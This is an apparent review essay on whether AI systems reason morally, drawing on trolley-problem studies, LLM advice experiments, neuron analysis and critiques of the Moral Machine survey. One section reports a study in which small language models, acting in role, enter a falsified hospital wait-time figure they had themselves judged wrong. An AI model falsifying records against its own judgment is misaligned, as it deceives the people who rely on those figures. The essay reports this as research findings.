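Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised Appiah's replies. They also gave GPT-4 one of his columns as a style guide, which reduces the problem with the student passages. People who compared the two pieces of advice without knowing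 the source preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, so the result is compatible with no preference.

In a second experiment, participants chose a human adviser 72.6% of the time when they had seen only the dilemma. This fell to 53.2% when they could read both pieces of advice with the sources named, and to 46.3% when the sources were hidden.

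Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared Appiah's columns with advice from the later model GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. Scientific American quotes the preprint as concluding that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings show that people value the advice, which is a reason to think it useful, but they don't establish expertise in moral reasoning. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human advice could write a good column by adapting what others have written, and readers who see only the finished column can't tell whether it did.

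### What else might moral reasoning require?

Moral reasoning may require giving the right answer for the right reason. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business, not out of honesty. A language model with a bias towards "no" would reject the push in Footbridge even if the man's life had no influence on its answer. Changing the story can partly test for this bias, since a model that only favours "no" would also reject acts that harm nobody.

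Another proposed requirement is understanding. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen, one of the inventors of the moral Turing test, distinguished following moral principles from understanding them, and thought even following them was a remote prospect for machines. Aharoni and colleagues raise the possibility that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, persuasive talk without regard for what is true. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* adds that a phone can be "smart" without being thoughtful, insightful or wise.

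If understanding means applying an idea to new cases and noticing where it doesn't fit, the changed versions of Loop already test for part of it. But some philosophers mean more than this. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who follows written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, and answers them perfectly without understanding any Chinese. If machines lack moral understanding in the same way, no set of answers will show that they lack it.

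Others think that moral judgment requires concern for others, and therefore feelings. Meincke and colleagues note that many ethicists and philosophers think computers can't make moral judgments because these depend on experiences such as joy and suffering. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* likewise says that people often regard the capacity to think and feel as a prerequisite for moral agency.

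Concern for others seems more necessary for being a good person than for working out whether an act is permissible. A judge who feels nothing for either party can still apply the law of battery correctly. But if Greene is right about Footbridge, a system without emotion can't judge that case by the same process people use, however well it reasons.

Moral reasoning might also require responsibility, because we usually expect people to answer for their moral decisions. Programs that decide trolley problems face no consequences for a bad verdict. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers future robots that act on internal states resembling beliefs, desires and values, and can revise those states themselves. But responsibility seems to require more than reasoning. Children can work out that pushing someone off a bridge would be wrong well before adults hold them fully responsible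 for what they do.

### Could the right function be enough?

On the opposing view, moral reasoning depends only on what a system does with information and requires nothing else, such as feeling. The Gradient article cites a 2015 argument of this kind by Bertram Malle and Scheutz. They argue that a robot would display choice and intentional action if it gathered information about the world and used it to guide its actions towards its goals.

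Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define moral reasoning entirely in computational terms. An agent represents whoever the situation affects, works out how its actions would change their states, and adds up the value of the results. "Breadth" measures how many individuals and relationships the agent represents, and "depth" is how many steps ahead it looks. With depth *H*, the agent estimates the value of a plan as

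value = *U*(0) + γ*U*(1) + γ²*U*(2) + … + γ^*H* *U*(*H*),

where *U*(*t*) is how well everyone is doing at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Two agents with the same values can disagree only because they differ in depth, the number of steps ahead they predict. Suppose that, in a version of Loop with nobody on the side track, the trolley leaves the main track at step 1 and comes round to hit the five at step 4. An agent with a depth of 2 concludes that turning the trolley saves everyone, while an agent with a depth of 4 predicts that the five will die.

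The definition is precise enough to program, but it covers only moral views that can be expressed as a total value. The formula has no separate place for a rule against using someone as a means, so a designer would have to include the rule in *U*. Kanwal and colleagues treat such rules as efficient strategies for agents with limited time and information. Someone who thinks using a person is wrong in itself would say their definition leaves out part of what moral reasoning is about.

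To apply this functional view, researchers have to look at how a system reaches its answers, because a function connects inputs to outputs through particular internal steps. The table of six verdicts lacks those steps, so matching answers are not enough. Scheutz can therefore consistently reject the moral Turing test while holding that the right kind of processing would amount to choice.

### Does it help that people can read a program's derivation?

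The reasoning of a rule-based system is easier to check, because anyone who knows the notation can follow the derivation from the facts to the verdict. If a program forbids the push in Footbridge, the derivation shows which rule excluded it and which facts triggered the rule, so a reader can tell whether the program was just responding to the word "push".

However, some programs start from premises that nearly contain the answer. In ACORDA's encoding of Switch, a person has already labelled the man's death as an unintended killing. The program draws a valid conclusion from that label, which is reasoning of a kind, but a person has answered the difficult question of whether the killing was intended. Programs that derive the difference between means and side effects from a causal description can more plausibly be said to reason about the case, although a person still decides what counts as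 a harm.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learns part of its procedure from a professional ethicist. The ethicist considers situations such as a patient refusing treatment and indicates which response is right. For each possible response, the ethicist also assigns an intensity to each of four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The program then searches for a rule that explains all the ethicist's choices in terms of these intensities.

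A reader can inspect the rule that MedEthEx finds, and the rule can apply to new cases, which a stored table of answers can't. But the rule only approximates the advice of the one ethicist the program learned from, and the program can't learn from two ethicists who disagree. It also can't determine how badly a treatment would violate a patient's autonomy.

People also start from judgments they don't derive. Someone who reads Footbridge sees the shove as an attack but couldn't prove that it is one. The reader gets this starting point from the story, though, whereas ACORDA and MedEthEx get theirs from a person who has already interpreted the story. Language models interpret the story themselves, but their internal steps are harder to read than a logical derivation.

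### What happens inside a language model?

Researchers have begun to examine those steps. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons, or small computing units, were most active in a small language model as it processed 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform on which an AI system describes each neuron by finding the text that activates it most strongly. They then counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained suitable terms.

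In 31 of the prompts, the model had to weigh one life against five in a trolley problem. About half of these varied the switching mechanism, and the rest varied who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. The researchers kept only one answer to each prompt, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

About 5% of the neurons listed for each type of prompt were ethics-related. But they ranked higher in the trolley problems, where the most active one was typically third on the list, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Other neurons near the top responded to details of the setting, such as the lever.

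One explanation is that the model gives more weight to moral considerations when lives are at stake. Another is that words such as "kill" and "save" activate these neurons without the neurons affecting the verdict. The data fit both explanations because Dasdan and colleagues observed the neurons without changing them. They point out that a high rank doesn't prove influence, and that a share of 5% doesn't prove that ethics plays a small part, since a network can spread moral information across neurons whose descriptions don't mention morality. They also did not check the machine-written descriptions against these prompts.

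To find out what the neurons contribute, researchers would have to intervene on them. They could suppress the ethics-related neurons while the model judges Loop and Man-in-front, and check whether any difference between its verdicts disappears. Suppressing the neurons for levers should not change the difference. Dasdan and colleagues propose a general standard of this kind, called mechanistic alignment, which requires morally relevant features inside the model to cause its answers, even when the wording of the problem changes. They cite other studies in which altering moral representations inside language models changed the output, but this doesn't show that these representations determine verdicts on trolley problems.

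### Do models act on their own judgments?

A trolley problem elicits an opinion, but a system might give a good opinion and then act against it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Principled Under Pressure* with 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral norm would bring an advantage. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes, and three people's jobs depend on the bonus.

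OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, answered two questions about Dana's choice. In the first, it read about Dana in the third person and judged which option was right. In the second, it chose as if it were Dana. It consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but as Dana it entered the false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In a version without the bonus and the threat to jobs, false entries were no longer the majority.

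Across the scenarios that passed the study's checks, about one in five of OLMo-3's choices was the option it had judged wrong. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its judgments, but the study did not detect this in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and the Llama model started from the same pretrained network, so the difference must come from fine-tuning.

The two questions also differed in format. The models could reason in writing before they judged, but had to choose an action by giving a single letter. This may explain some of the gap. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgments. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the models that showed no gap had the same format.

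In another set of scenarios, following a written rule would harm somebody who wasn't present. Reasoning before acting still made OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule. They may have responded to the rule's existence rather than its purpose. If so, their good behaviour in the hospital scenario is less impressive, because following the rule there was also the morally better choice.

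A language model that rejects the push in Footbridge when asked for an opinion might still push the man if it were controlling a robot on the bridge. A model with such a gap between verdict and action could still reason morally, since people also act against their own moral judgments, but its verdicts alone would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Measuring more than verdicts

Several proposals for measuring moral competence therefore examine more than the final answer. Dasdan and colleagues cite a roadmap by Haas and colleagues for evaluating moral competence in language models. An earlier proposal, *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, puts an agent in a small simulated world where it learns to balance profit against fair dealing. A researcher can then watch how the agent's choices change as dishonesty becomes more profitable, which a yes-or-no verdict would not show.

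In the Moral Competence Test, which psychologists developed for people, respondents rate arguments on both sides of a dilemma. The arguments correspond to Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. Someone with high competence should recognise a good argument even when it supports the side they disagree with.

*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* gave this test to ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, 50 times each. One dilemma concerns workers who take action against their company. ChatGPT 4.0 gave the second-stage argument supporting the workers an average rating of 0.32 and the one opposing them 2.26. It gave the first-stage arguments average ratings of −0.34 for the supporting one and 1.18 for the opposing one.

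These differences could mean that ChatGPT 4.0 rated arguments partly by which side they supported. But arguments from the same stage aren't necessarily equally good, so it may have been responding to a real difference in quality. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a system rate the same argument in two cases where it favors different choices. For example, "five lives outweigh one" supports both turning the trolley in Switch and pushing the man in Footbridge. A system that calls the argument decisive in Switch and worthless in Footbridge would have to identify what else differs between the cases.

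## Are people's trolley answers the right standard for a machine?

People's trolley answers are the right standard for a program meant to explain how people judge, but not for a machine meant to act well. People's answers vary with the order in which they see the dilemmas, so a psychologist's model should reproduce that effect. But a self-driving car would be faulty if whether it swerved depended on which emergency it had handled last.

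Researchers often go from describing people's moral judgments to treating them as a standard for machines. According to LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad has said that the Moral Machine survey was originally meant only to describe those judgments. Yet Awad and two of his coauthors on the survey helped propose a voting system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions.

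### What is a thought experiment for?

LaCroix objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a data set plus a measure of how well a program does on it. A higher score at labelling photographs means more correct labels, because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows an apple. The Moral Machine's data set contains people's preferences, so a higher score on it means only closer agreement with the average respondent. Calling that score a measure of ethical behaviour substitutes survey data for moral facts.

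According to LaCroix, philosophers never meant trolley problems to test whether people give the right answers. Foot used trams to help her understand abortion because readers have fewer fixed opinions about trams. Comparing her cases shows only that if someone accepts one act and rejects the other, a particular principle may explain why.

LaCroix goes too far in claiming that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Foot thought it was obvious that her driver should steer towards the one man, and her argument depends on readers agreeing. Some trolley layouts aren't dilemmas. If the main track is empty and a man is standing on the side track, throwing the switch kills him without saving anyone, and a machine that throws it is faulty. Easy cases like this can reveal a bad machine, but passing them doesn't show that a machine is good.

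People who think there are no objective moral facts can also reply that social acceptability may be the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but says that researchers seldom describe their results as measuring social acceptability. A company could advertise a car as ethical when it had only shown that the car's decisions match survey answers.

Königs argues in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* that the lessons for machine ethics depend on whether our intuitions respond to morally relevant differences between cases. A designer has a reason to build in people's objection to pushing the man in Footbridge if they object because it is wrong to use somebody as a means, but much less reason if they object because shoving feels worse than pulling a lever. The boxcar stories suggest that people respond to both features, so even a very accurate model of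 their verdicts would probably include some influences that a machine should ignore.

### One driver's choice and a whole fleet's rule

Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". The survey presents one crash at a time, but a manufacturer has to choose a rule for every car it sells. This problem would remain even if every respondent answered wisely.

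If every self-driving car follows the majority's answer, a slight preference in a survey becomes an absolute rule on the road. Suppose 55% of drivers would hit an elderly pedestrian to avoid a child, and 45% would do the reverse. Human drivers would then hit the elderly person in 55 of every 100 such crashes, while the self-driving cars would do so in all 100.

Jaques imagines a supermarket car park under this rule. Children run about safely while cars veer into the elderly, who can no longer go shopping. The picture is exaggerated, since a slow car can nearly always brake, but the rule would still put most of the remaining risk, however small, on one group.

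Other rules also look worse as policies than as single choices. If cars swerve onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, the road becomes the safer place to walk. If they spare only people who are crossing legally, the penalty for jaywalking can be death. Jaques would rather change the surroundings, with guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines, and perhaps leave the few unavoidable cases to chance. People answering trolley questions can't suggest changes to the surroundings, because they must choose between two ways of killing people.

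This is a strong objection to the Moral Machine's questions, but not to surveys in general. Researchers could describe a policy and its likely effects, then ask whether people would accept it. The overfishing experiments suggest that people can reason this way.

### What can a survey tell a designer?

Scheutz and Malle defend surveys as evidence of what people expect from robots. Researchers can give people the same dilemma with either a human or a robot in it and find out where their expectations of the two differ. The results can inform the functional, moral and legal requirements a robot must meet for its actions to be as acceptable as possible.

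Designers need to know what the public finds acceptable. If people find a robot's behaviour intolerable, they won't use the robot, however good the reasoning behind its behaviour. But acceptability works better as a limit on a designer's choices than as the goal. For example, a hospital might reject a robot policy that most patients would resent, without adopting every policy that most patients like.

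Others defend the Moral Machine as a way to start a public discussion. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) describe this as the project's aim but, as their title suggests, think the project has done harm. Jaques reports a similar complaint from engineers that talk of rare, gruesome crashes may frighten people away from cars that would make roads safer overall.

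### When the agent is a robot

Nearly all the human judgments that modellers try to match are about human agents. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, tested whether people give the same answers about a robot, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Their dilemma resembles Switch. A runaway train in a mine will kill four miners unless a repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants judged permissibility, wrongness and blame.

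Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, later compared Japanese participants with the earlier American ones in two experiments and reports parallel patterns of blame.

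A machine that copies verdicts about human agents may therefore do what people blame machines for. Mikhail's rules make throwing the switch permissible but not obligatory, so a robot that followed them could let the four miners die. The language models that favoured inaction in Cheung and colleagues' study would be even more likely to disappoint people.

The difference may also affect which theory fits. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomized experiments in which people judged machines mainly by outcomes and gave more weight to intentions when they judged humans. If that holds for trolley problems, double effect could describe judgments of people quite well but judgments of robots badly, and the weight of 0.8 that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put on intention would be too high for a robot.

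People don't always want robots to save the greatest number. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* tested a choice between rescuing one innocent accident victim and rescuing two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued the one. Every option was a rescue, so they weren't just condemning a robot for doing nothing.

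The difference also depends on the question asked. In *AI in the Sky*, participants considered a drone strike by a human pilot or by one of two artificial agents. For each agent, more than 80% said it should launch the missile, but patterns of blame still differed between agents. A designer who asked only what the agent should do would have missed the difference in blame. The researchers suggest that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify its decision.

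Some people may object to the machine deciding at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies in which people opposed machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. A survey that makes people choose between two robot verdicts can't detect this objection.

### Do people do what they say they would?

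If a trolley answer is a poor guide to what people do, a machine that copies it isn't copying human conduct. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether such answers predict behavior, using a dilemma that seemed real. Students in Ghent saw a cage with five mice, a cage with one mouse and an electroshock machine wired to both. They were told that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock.

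Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% left the button alone. Of another 83 who only read a description of it, 34% said they would leave it alone. All the students had also rated ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. Among those who only read the description, students who favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no relationship. In the lab the ratio was 1.35, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from 1. But students who favoured sacrifice had fewer doubts and less discomfort.

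Four groups of researchers published commentaries on the experiment. Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most damaging statistical point in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*. Only one of the two results was significant, but that doesn't show that they differ. When Evans and Brandt compared the relationships directly, they found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that the experiment was too small to settle this, but maintained that the lab result on its own was good evidence against a strong link.

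Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, combined each student's ratings of acting and not acting into one score and found a borderline relationship with behaviour. They also argue that trolley problems are better for studying why the same person answers Switch and Footbridge differently than for predicting which people will act. Most models of trolley judgment are also built to explain that difference, so a weak link with behaviour does little to undermine them.

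In a commentary, Colman and two co-authors (2019) doubt that the students believed in the shocks. The original data give this some support. Only 12 students were certain that no shock would come, but on average students put the chance of no shock at 55%. Bostyn and Roets answer that the results stayed the same when they took scepticism into account.

Colman and co-authors had also found the opposite pattern when participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child there would lose a meal instead.

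| Who chose | What they could redirect | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian students | A shock, from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| British participants | A lost meal, from five children to one | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants | A lost meal, from five children to one | 73% | 49% |

So people do not always sacrifice the one more readily in real life than on paper. In a related study, some participants could intervene only by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat, as in Footbridge. They were less likely to call this permissible than clicking a switch, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people did each. If larger studies confirm this, the contrast that most trolley models are meant to explain may be much weaker in people's behaviour than in their judgments.

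Later experiments found a clearer link between answers and actions. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether two people would receive a real, painful shock or a third person would receive it instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" the choices, according to the abstract, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those answers still predicted their choices, which is impressive after so long, but losing a dollar is far less serious than losing a life.

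When the participants in the shock experiments faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. A program that receives only the numbers on each side can't do this, because it has no record of who suffered last time. Fairness over time could matter for a robot that makes similar decisions about the same patients every day.

Surveys can still be useful evidence of public expectations. Bialek (2019) points out that hardly anyone will face a real trolley dilemma, but we constantly judge other people's decisions as "moral backseat drivers". The public will judge a robot's choices in the same way. What people do in an emergency isn't an obvious standard for a machine either, since they may act out of panic.

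### What gets lost when the majority decides?

The Moral Machine's respondents tended to favour the fit and the wealthy and to sacrifice people who were old, overweight or homeless. Jaques calls many of these results repugnant and notes that they differ substantially from what professional policymakers and ethicists endorse. The people who would be sacrificed are too few to prevent it by voting. Constitutions protect minorities from majorities for this reason, but a program fitted to the average answer offers no such protection unless somebody adds it.

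The sample makes this worse because it overrepresents people in countries with easy internet access. The majority answer can also depend on the proportion of men and women who respond, as it did for Loop, and on the order of the stories.

Defenders of majority verdicts can argue that no better standard is available. Psychologists who study reasoning can check answers against logic or probability theory, but the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell hold that no moral theory is established well enough to check moral judgments in the same way. LaCroix agrees that nobody has a proven moral theory, and says dilemmas would be a legitimate test if someone did. The lack of a proven theory is a good reason not to mark people wrong for rejecting the push in Footbridge, but it doesn't make the majority right. Designers also don't need a complete theory to reject a rule that ranks people's lives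 by wealth.

Majority verdicts can also contradict one another, even if every individual is consistent. Suppose people divide equally into three groups.

| Group | Is it wrong to use a person's body to save others? | Does the agent in Loop do that? | Is the act in Loop wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two-thirds accept the principle, two-thirds think it applies to Loop, and two-thirds still permit the act. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A rule-based system built on the majority's principle would forbid the act in Loop, while a model fitted to the majority's verdicts would permit it. Both systems reflect the majority's views, so a designer has to decide whether principles or verdicts matter more.

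### Choosing between rules and learning

Once agreement with people is no longer the goal, other differences between rule-based and learned systems matter more, such as how easily an engineer can find the source of a bad verdict. In a logic program, the source is a particular rule or fact. In the improved Moral Machine model, it may be a combination of overlapping weights. A language model can explain its own answer, but the explanation may be wrong.

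Rules also allow stronger guarantees before anyone uses the system. ACORDA has a constraint against intentional killing, so an engineer can prove that the program will never select a scenario labeled as an intentional killing. The proof relies on correct encoding, however, and a wrong label or a mismatched name could allow the program to select a scenario that involves one.

With a large learned model, engineers mostly have to rely on testing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those tested, and only while the model stays the same. GPT-4o's answers to Switch changed within nine days.

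Logic programs and learned models can both be awkward to correct. An engineer who adds a rule to a logic program can rerun every old case to see what else changed. The effects of retraining a learned model are harder to predict. For example, fine-tuning gave Llama 3.1 a bias towards inaction. But a few hundred new examples can improve a learned model in cases where nobody knows how to write the rule.

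Unforeseen cases are hard for both learned and rule-based systems. Learned systems need many examples, and LaCroix points out that crashes are rare in the data cars collect. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the street. Its software had alternately classified her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. An explicit rule against hitting people wouldn't have solved this by itself, because the software would have applied it only while it classified her as a person. On the road, no person encodes the situation for a rule-based system, so it depends on learned perception for its facts.

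Rules let a designer decide what happens when facts are missing. Under one of ACORDA's rules, the program assumes a man is on the side track unless it can establish that the track is empty. The opposite rule would have it assume the track is empty unless it could establish that someone was there. Both rules give the same result when the sensors work. When the sensors fail, a program using the first rule assumes there is somebody to protect, while one using the second may send a trolley into a person it hasn't detected.
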